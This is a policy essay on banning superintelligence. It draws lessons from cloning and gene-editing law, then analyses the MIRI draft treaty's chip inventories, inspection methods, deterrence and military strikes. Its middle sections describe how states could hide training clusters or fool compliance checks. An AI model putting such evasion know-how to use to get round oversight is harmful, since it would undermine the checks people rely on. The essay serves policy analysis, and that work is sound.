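Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 required a licence to create or use a human embryo outside the body. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". The Act also banned the cloning method that people then expected, replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. But the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep used an unfertilised egg. A human embryo made this way would never go through fertilisation, so it arguably fell outside both the licensing rules and the ban.

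The government's lawyers advised in 1997 that a court would look at the purpose of the Act rather than its literal words. Baroness Knight reminded ministers that two senior lawyers in the House of Lords had warned that the Act did not cover cloned embryos (Hansard, 2001). Ministers promised an explicit ban in August 2000 but left it out of their next legislative programme. The ProLife Alliance, a pressure group that opposed all cloning, then went to court, arguing that cloning was unregulated. According to Pattinson and Kind, it hoped that winning would force Parliament to ban cloning completely.

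On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane ruled for the ProLife Alliance. Within hours Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who wanted to clone a baby, told the BBC that he planned to work in Britain, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain rushes to close legal loophole on human cloning*. The government introduced a bill on 21 November. The Lords and the Commons each passed it in one day, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling.

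The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* created one offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison: placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The offence doesn't mention cloning. Lord Hunt, the minister responsible, said that such terms meant different things to different people in a fast-moving science. Because the wording named the one method Parliament allowed, it could cover even techniques then thought impossible, as his colleague Hazel Blears told the Commons in Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*.

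Critics pointed out that the Act did not stop anyone from putting a cloned embryo into an animal or an artificial womb, or from making one in Britain and exporting it. Lord Brennan, a former chairman of the Bar, proposed an amendment under which courts would treat anyone who created or kept such an embryo without a licence as intending to commit the offence. The amendment, recorded in Hansard, closely resembles the MIRI draft's presumption that unauthorised developers are aiming for superintelligence. The Lords passed the bill without it.

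The Court of Appeal reversed Crane's ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the reversal in March 2003. In Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, the lawyer Emily Jackson explains that the judges took "where fertilisation is complete" to specify when regulation begins, not how an embryo must come into being. *Applying Laws Across Time* argues that they had in effect rewritten the statute, since no reading of those words covers an embryo created without fertilisation. It adds that people may not have fair notice of what a law forbids if judges can extend it to inventions that Parliament never considered. Prosecutors under a British ban on superintelligence should not count on courts to interpret it as broadly, because judges are more reluctant to extend a law that could send someone to prison for life.

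In 2008 the UK Parliament replaced the 2001 Act with a fuller list of what is allowed. Doctors may place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman, which must come from the fertilisation of a permitted egg by permitted sperm, with no altered DNA and no added cells, so new techniques are illegal by default. Ministers may make exceptions to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and the regulator approved the first such treatment in 2017. But the law still defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", and scientists have begun to build embryo-like structures from stem cells. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* discusses whether the most complete of these count as embryos under the limits on research.

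An AI law could also list the permitted training methods and forbid the rest, as the MIRI draft does for medium-sized training runs. This would burden AI developers much more than it burdens fertility clinics, which repeat a few standard procedures. AI developers constantly change their methods, so they would keep needing approval for harmless changes.

A mistake in the definition would also be harder to repair. Antinori could not have produced a baby in 19 days, but a company that won a similar ruling might finish training a model, or send a copy abroad, before Parliament could act. Turning a frontier model into a superintelligence also might not involve a single physical event, comparable to placing an embryo in a woman, that a witness could describe in court.

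### Why nobody seems to have cloned a person

Focus.ua's *Клонировать людей никогда не начнут*, published in January 2026, reports that there was still no human clone after 30 years. In the best-known claim, Brigitte Boisselier, a French chemist who belonged to a UFO religion, announced a cloned baby called Eve in 2002 but never produced any evidence. In 2009 the fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos said he had placed 11 cloned embryos in four women without achieving a lasting pregnancy. Nobody verified this either. He reportedly worked in a secret laboratory, probably in the Middle East, where cloning was not banned. If his account is true, he got around the bans and failed for biological reasons. A healthy clone would look like any other child, so a secret success is possible, but the failure rates make it unlikely.

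Cloning's low success rates discourage attempts on humans. In 2003 researchers tried to revive the bucardo, an extinct Spanish mountain goat. According to Vedomosti, they made 439 embryos and implanted 57, which led to seven pregnancies and one birth. The kid died after seven minutes because of a malformed lung. Some clones do well, and four sheep made from the same cell material as Dolly lived for about ten years. But a doctor trying to clone a person would have to recruit many women for pregnancies that would mostly fail. Hi-News.ru's *Почему ученые до сих пор не клонировали человека* (2026) argues that danger, inefficiency and lack of need did more to stop human cloning than ethics or government bans did.

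Human reproductive cloning has become technically easier. Scientists have cloned more than 20 species of mammal, including macaque monkeys, which Chinese researchers cloned in 2018. An American team obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo in 2013. One of its members now works for a South Korean company that wants to treat patients with such cells, according to Clonell Therapeutics' *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?* (2026). Making the embryo was once the hard part, but a well-equipped clinic could probably do it now.

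Demand for human cloning has stayed weak. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor quoted by Focus.ua, sees no good reason to make human clones. Identical twins are clones of each other but still different people, so cloning can't bring back a dead child. Infertile couples can already use IVF and donated eggs or sperm. But some people pay about $50,000 for a clone of their dog, which suggests that a few would pay for a cloned child if it were safe and legal.

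The evidence on whether legal bans prevented human cloning is mixed. Antinori's announcement suggests that he cared where cloning was legal, but nobody has produced a clone in the American states without a ban. Better evidence comes from a related rule, in force in Britain and several other countries, that forbids scientists from keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. For decades nobody could keep one alive that long, so the rule didn't restrict research. In 2016 two teams reached about 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Five years later, their professional society dropped its own flat prohibition on going past 14 days.

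Failure rates and weak demand probably explain most of the restraint on cloning humans, but the causes are hard to separate because law and moral revulsion also prevented the human experiments that might have made cloning safer. Pattinson and Kind expect the near-universal condemnation of reproductive cloning to face a serious political challenge if the technique ever becomes as safe as IVF.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

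In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. Doctors already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his children, so the medical benefit was small.

Scientists had a clear norm against editing embryos for pregnancy. The organisers of a 2015 international summit had declared it irresponsible until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad social consensus. The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions. But the summit gave nobody the job of deciding when its conditions were met. He Jiankui's ethics application reportedly cited a later report by the American national academies as approval for such work, though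 that report required safeguards he did not have. Some foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not stop him.

China's rules prohibited implanting an edited embryo but set no criminal penalty for it. A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. Until then, its rules against cloning a person had been about as weak as its rules against editing one. Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys, but only editing led to human births, most likely because it was much easier. This is evidence from only one country, but it suggests that a norm without penalties offers weak protection once an ambitious person can easily break it.

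That norm is still under pressure. In June 2026 researchers reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, and others feared the work could "open the floodgates", according to Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026).

### What carries over to AI

Bans on human reproductive cloning show that governments can ban a technology before it has hurt anyone. The Council of Europe adopted its ban less than a year after the announcement of Dolly the sheep, without waiting for an estimate of the risk. At the time, no company was earning money from human cloning and no army wanted it. Legislators considering a ban on superintelligence no longer have that advantage, because the companies trying to build it already sell frontier AI to millions of customers.

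The patchwork of national laws against cloning is a less encouraging precedent for banning superintelligence. It was good enough for cloning because a child cloned in one country would not endanger people in another, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm countries that had banned it.

He Jiankui's case resembles AI development in that success was likely and promised fame. But he worked with a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment, while a frontier training run needs more resources and would be harder to hide, at least until better algorithms make it smaller.

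The 14-day rule on embryo research may be the most useful model for AI. Its limit is arbitrary, but any laboratory can check it, and it falls well before the stage that troubles people most. Scientists obeyed it when they could probably have gone further. But the rule had decades to become normal before it constrained anyone's research, while a cap on training compute at the levels in the treaty drafts would stop profitable work immediately.

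## Checking that states comply

A government that stops training large AI models will want to know that its rivals have stopped too. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would check this mainly by inspecting the world's AI chips. With enough access, inspectors could probably find a very large undeclared training run. They would find it harder to tell whether a known data centre was running an old model or training a new one, and hardest to detect research that needs little hardware.

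### Why chips are the easiest thing to control

AI chips are expensive and few companies can make them, whereas anyone can copy code or carry an idea across a border. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in AI chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Scher guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories produce nearly all the processors. China is building its own supply chain, but in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think production is unlikely to disperse in the next few years.

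Chips also use a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100 draws about 700 watts, so a data centre with 10,000 of them needs roughly 10 megawatts, including power for its other equipment, and one with 100,000 needs about 100 megawatts. The largest sites need transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Power use alone doesn't identify a data centre, because aluminium smelters and chemical plants also draw a heavy, steady load. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors visit such plants to confirm that they aren't data centres.

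### Declaring the chips that already exist

The draft measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", each equal to about 10^15 operations a second. Article V covers any cluster of AI chips with more capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed this threshold, as would a single rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips or any supercomputer. Very few individuals own that much hardware, but some universities and start-ups do.

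Each government would have 120 days to find every such cluster and move it into a declared facility. It would give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' types, locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are if their owners admitted inspectors. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Nobody could transfer a chip without 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

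The commentary on the draft sets out a slower timetable than the 120-day deadline in Article V allows. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would need two years to reach the smallest. Negotiators would therefore have to change either the timetable or the deadline.

Sales records would help show whether a government had declared everything. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million belonging to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI used public information, but governments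 could demand much more.

An inventory would have to be nearly complete, however. One that was 99% complete would still miss about 200,000 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s and somebody ran them together, they could perform 5 × 10^26 operations, the estimated amount used to train Grok 4, in about a month.

New chips should be easier to follow. Under Article VI, inspectors would track them from the manufacture of the processor and memory to installation in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, but they assess only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. Tracking chips to installation matters because sales controls alone do not stop smuggling. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into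 China.

### Finding a large undeclared training run

The size of a cluster determines both how easily outsiders can find it and what it can train:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 58 days | Very probably |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 1.6 years | Probably |
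| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 16 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 160 years | Probably not |

The last column combines the judgements of Scher and colleagues and of Koopmanschap and Barten, who broadly agree. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, while smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. These judgements apply only when nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to hide.

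Satellites therefore can't enforce the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, which a cluster of 1,000 chips would pass in under two weeks. They are much better at exposing an attempt to match the biggest models of 2025, which would take many years on a cluster small enough to be hard to see. This is a good argument for a low limit, since a state could exceed it by a wide margin and still be far from the frontier. But the advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in about two years.

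Other governments could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. But the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory, which no single country can do under the chemical weapons treaty. A veto would at least look suspicious. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do.

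### Telling permitted use from training

Inspectors at a declared data centre would have to check that it was used only for running existing models (inference) and for any approved training. Article VII lets them use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and compare the operator's records with what the chips did.

Training requires far more communication between chips than inference does, which offers one way to tell them apart. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, a full update is 200 gigabytes and would take about 27 minutes to send over a link that carries one gigabit a second. Chips doing inference, such as answering users' questions, mostly send text, and 10,000 tokens a second would use less than a thousandth of that link's capacity. Slow connections between groups of chips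 would hamper a large training run but barely affect inference. Scher accepts that this approach might stop working if researchers found ways to train with less communication, which is one reason the draft restricts such research.

Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. If 1% of the records were false and a false record always failed the check, checking 300 records would catch at least one false record about 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues say that how to design checks that a dishonest operator couldn't fool is still an unsolved problem.

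The accounting would also have to be very precise. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in three hours, which is 0.4% of a month. Inspectors who could account for 99% of its monthly activity would still not know whether it had broken the limit.

### How much of the technology is ready

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the research institute RAND, interviewed 18 experts for a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the hardware methods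 until research advances substantially.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reached a similar conclusion. They think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will, although most of the methods they studied need years of development. Both worked at MIRI, so this is not an independent check on MIRI's treaty. The most specific estimates are:

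| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Now, if governments grant access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation | Now, but with unclear effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Whether they could join a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
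| Secure devices added to existing chips | What the chips are doing | Under two years to design and test one version, plus time to install it (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Security features in new chips | What the chips are doing | Two to five years to develop, then perhaps four to produce the chips (MIRI draft) |

The estimate for new chips dates from 2024, and Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the following year. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the technical solutions as proposed but not finished. But they consider declared facilities the easier part of the problem, because inspectors can always have the chips switched off. Article VII requires this wherever monitoring can't give enough assurance.

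A treaty that took effect soon would therefore depend heavily on people inside data centres. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. But nuclear inspectors can measure and seal nuclear material, whereas inspectors in a data centre can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a model or running one.

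### Research that needs little hardware

Some advances in AI require only a few people and ordinary computers, so satellites and chip inspectors would miss them. Under Article IX, countries would instead monitor researchers. Each country would set up an agency to stay in contact with people working on topics close to the restricted ones and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that seem especially risky.

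Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, which is few enough to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on an unfamiliar method might escape notice. In his 2025 talk, Scher called this one of the plan's weak points.

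Supporters of a ban hope that someone inside a secret project would report it. If each member had an independent 1% chance of doing so, a project with 100 members would have a 63% chance of exposure, but one with five members would have only a 5% chance. Even the 63% figure is probably too high, because a government would choose people it trusted and threaten those it didn't. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years, even though tens of thousands of people worked on it. AI researchers might be more willing to talk if they believed that their own project could kill them. The draft would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

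Inspectors could also find indirect evidence of forbidden research, such as an unapproved technique in a medium-sized training run. Governments could pay researchers to do something else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center found peaceful work for the country's nuclear scientists to keep them from selling their skills.

These checks would give much less assurance than inspectors could get from counting chips, even though the chip limits depend on the research ban to stay effective.

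### Trade secrets and civil liberties

A company that wanted approval for a medium-sized training run would have to show the American and Chinese inspectors all its code and data. The inspectors could not take data away, but the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered. A French or South Korean company might reasonably fear that its foreign competitors would benefit. The draft also promises to protect commercial secrets, but does not explain how that is compatible with sharing everything with both governments.

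Armed forces and intelligence agencies also own clusters above the limit. The draft would allow fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites and rely more on automatic monitoring, which is the least developed part of the system. Until it improves, these agencies would have to admit inspectors, switch off their chips or leave other countries unsure whether they are complying.

The controls on research affect civil liberties more directly. Officials would question scientists and track their jobs because of what they know, even if nobody suspected them of a crime. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in tyranny, since it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of the technology. That may be a good reason to prefer the treaty to a race, but it does not show that the treaty's safeguards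 are adequate. An authoritarian government could use the same records to watch its critics. Its compliance would also be the hardest to verify, because its citizens would take the greatest risk by speaking to inspectors.

To limit abuse, Baker and colleagues would verify only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement. They would also use devices that check compliance without revealing a company's models or data. They are confident that verification can work for projects of that size, but the MIRI draft starts at 16 chips. Raising that threshold to 1,000 would exempt most universities and small companies, but the owner of an unmonitored cluster could then pass the training limit in 12 days. Governments that wanted less intrusive inspections would have to accept a smaller safety margin.

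## States that refuse, and the threat of force

Inspectors can only check countries that admit them. A ban would need the consent of the United States and China above all, because most frontier AI development takes place there. It would also need some way of dealing with countries that refuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

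### Two views of the race

Whether the two governments would agree to stop depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose that each can either stop or race. If both stop, neither gains or loses anything. If one races alone, it gains 4 points and the other loses 4. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so these gains and losses cancel out, but each spends 1 point on racing. The numbers are invented, and the American result comes first in each pair:

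| No danger | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −4, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, −4 | −1, −1 |

Each country does better by racing to build superintelligence, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty could help, but each side would always be tempted to cheat.

Now suppose that any race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that costs each country 100 points. A country that races alone can expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 100 = −6.4 points. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

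| 10% chance of catastrophe | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −13.6, −6.4 |
| **US races** | −6.4, −13.6 | −10.9, −10.9 |

If China stops, the United States now does better by stopping too. With these payoffs, this becomes true once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 4/104, or about 3.8%. The threshold depends on the value of winning. If winning added 50 points and losing subtracted 50, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed a third.

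In the second table, peace is not guaranteed, because each country would still race if it expected the other to. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the United States should stop if it is at least 30% confident that China will. With a 5% chance, it would need about 70% confidence. Good inspections matter in either case. Stopping alone would be the better choice only if a second competitor made the race more dangerous, for example by raising the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 13%.

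Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If China put it at 10% and the United States at 1%, the United States would still want to race, and China would then do better by racing too. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. He is right if the technology can't be controlled, but a government that expects to control it will think the first table describes its situation. Scher and colleagues call the race "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat illusory, yet they concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop.

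### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would start talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session during trade negotiations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

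The Americans call these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because of Trump's preferred word for AI, not because the talks are about banning superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation".

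The incident channel could be useful if something like the attack on Hugging Face crossed a border. But the analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would have to agree on which ones to pass on.

Bessent added in November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made by AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Xi also urged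 Trump to help "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next AI talks.

None of these agreements limits what either country may build. On 20 November Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Trump also said he would accept moderate safety rules unless they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Both leaders talk about a shared danger, but their policies fit the first table better than the second. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can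 catch up.

### Export controls and sanctions

The mildest way to deal with a country that stays out is to refuse to sell it AI chips. Article I of the MIRI draft would deny non-parties the chips and the equipment to make them. Very few companies make advanced chips, so most countries could not easily replace the lost supply. Countries that joined could get security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted uses.

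The United States already limits chip sales to China. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres.

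These controls may provoke retaliation. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. Many saw the ban as a response to American chip controls. China has suspended it, but only until 27 January 2027 (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*). The controls also depend on allies. A bill in Congress could force the Dutch company ASML to stop supplying and servicing chipmaking equipment in China, and UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China* reports that European trade ministers have discussed the bill. China is ordering few H200s as it tries to build its own chip industry, though Bessent thinks it is many years behind.

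The current controls are also designed to help the United States win the race, so Beijing has little reason to see them as a safety measure. They would work much better if China joined a ban, because China is the country most likely to supply chips to countries that the United States had cut off. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti proposes starting with agreements between individual countries, backed by deterrence and the West's control over chips. A Western coalition could slow China down this way, but it would be trying to coerce the country whose cooperation it most needs.

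The next step is sanctions, which the MIRI draft's Executive Council could call for after finding a violation. Members could freeze assets or refuse visas. The United States has already used sanctions in the AI race. According to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, the US Treasury accused a Chinese AI start-up of stealing trade secrets and sanctioned it, and China's commerce ministry called the move baseless.

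Sanctions can work, but usually slowly. The UN Security Council first imposed them over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran agreed to detailed limits in 2015. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran then enriched uranium far beyond those limits. A country with enough chips could finish a large training run in months, long before comparable sanctions had much effect.

### Sabotage and military strikes

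Governments could also try to damage a project secretly. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to sabotage Iranian uranium centrifuges. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of them. American officials thought it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but outside experts suspected the delay was much shorter. A similar attack on an AI project might corrupt its training data or disable its cooling.

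Keeping sabotage secret makes it easier for the target country to avoid retaliating, because its leaders don't have to admit that anyone attacked them. But if they mistake the sabotage for an ordinary breakdown, they won't learn that they should stop developing superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME went much further. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of AI chips, governments should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear attacks or for terrorism against AI companies. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant conventional strikes by governments enforcing an international agreement. He opposed violence by individuals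 and had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. The clarification doesn't change the most alarming part of the proposal, which is that governments would carry out a conventional strike even if the target threatened to respond with nuclear weapons.

Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty lets a member take "Protective Actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and members must try other measures first except in emergencies. An attacker may not annex territory or overthrow the government. It must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate.

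A member could attack without anyone's permission, because the Executive Council reviews an attack only after it has begun. The United States or China could then veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. A non-party has made no promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues reply that countries would act in self-defence with or without a treaty, and that written limits make abuse less likely. That is a reasonable defence of the limits, but it does not justify letting either superpower veto a finding against itself.

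### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that threats could restrain AI development without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that aggressively pursues AI dominance faces "the threat of preventive sabotage" from its rivals, in the words of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

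The threats begin with spying and hidden sabotage and could rise to open cyberattacks and airstrikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this standoff already exists, since neither superpower would sit by while the other gained a decisive advantage. They want governments to make the standoff more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

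The MIRI draft would ban everyone from building superintelligence and provides for force against those who refuse. MAIM has no common prohibition. Each state decides for itself which foreign projects are intolerable, and states could still compete in making chips and ordinary AI. A state could have either of two reasons to take part. It may fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, or that the rival will keep control and dominate everyone else. A government that dismisses the risk of extinction could therefore still join in. The weakness of MAIM is that governments could also agree to divide the benefits and build superintelligence together, which a ban is meant to prevent.

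### When a threat is credible

A threat deters only if the target believes that the attacker would carry it out. Suppose an attacker puts the chance that a project will cause a catastrophe at p. A strike would remove a fraction r of that risk, and the catastrophe would kill L people. The strike itself would kill C people and have a chance e of starting a wider war that killed W people. Counting only deaths, the attacker should strike if:

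p × r × L > C + e × W

Take a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people and a strike that would halve its probability. Let the chance of escalation be 5% and the number of deaths in the wider war 2 billion. The strike would then cost 100 million expected deaths, which makes the few thousand people who might die in the attack itself almost irrelevant to the calculation. The decision depends on what the attacker believes about the project:

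| Attacker's estimate of the danger | Expected deaths averted | Strike? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 million | No |
| 1% | 40 million | No |
| 2.5% | 100 million | Break-even |
| 10% | 400 million | Yes |
| 50% | 2 billion | Yes |

The other assumptions matter just as much. If the target could quickly rebuild, so that the strike removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 12.5%. If, in addition, the chance of escalation were 20% instead of 5%, the break-even point would rise to 50%.

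Many researchers estimate the danger from future AI at 10% or more, but they might give a lower figure for one foreign data centre. A threat to start a war over a training run slightly above the MIRI draft's compute limit would not be credible. Supporters of a ban like a low limit because it leaves a wide safety margin, but that margin also makes the threat of force less credible. Governments would need milder penalties for small violations and would have to reserve strikes for projects that looked really dangerous.

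A threat's credibility also depends on the attacker's public statements. An American president who says that whoever wins the race wins everything can't easily convince China that he would risk nuclear war to stop superintelligence because it is too dangerous to build. He could more plausibly threaten to attack to avoid losing the race, and China could make the same threat against American data centres.

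### What happened after strikes on nuclear facilities

In June 1981 Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor shortly before it was due to start, but the attack may have increased the danger of an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi records and interviewed scientists from the programme, found in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that Iraq had no firm plan to build a bomb before the attack. Afterwards Saddam Hussein began a larger secret programme based on enriching uranium, which was close to success when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. The attack is often described as a success because Iraq never built a nuclear weapon.

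Scher and colleagues also cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent. Iraq had obstructed inspectors, so suspicion was reasonable. But American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, which left no such programme for the bombing to delay. An AI treaty that treats a refusal to cooperate as evidence of guilt could likewise lead to an attack on a programme that does not exist.

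The largest recent test came in June 2025, when Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities and the United States joined nine days later. Trump said the sites had been obliterated. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at only a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could start enriching uranium again within months. These estimates partly measured different things, since Iran could repair some centrifuges long before it could rebuild the whole programme.

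The attacks also made Iran harder to monitor. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. It then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the material was. Another war with Iran followed in 2026. That November, Trump was still telling Xi that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

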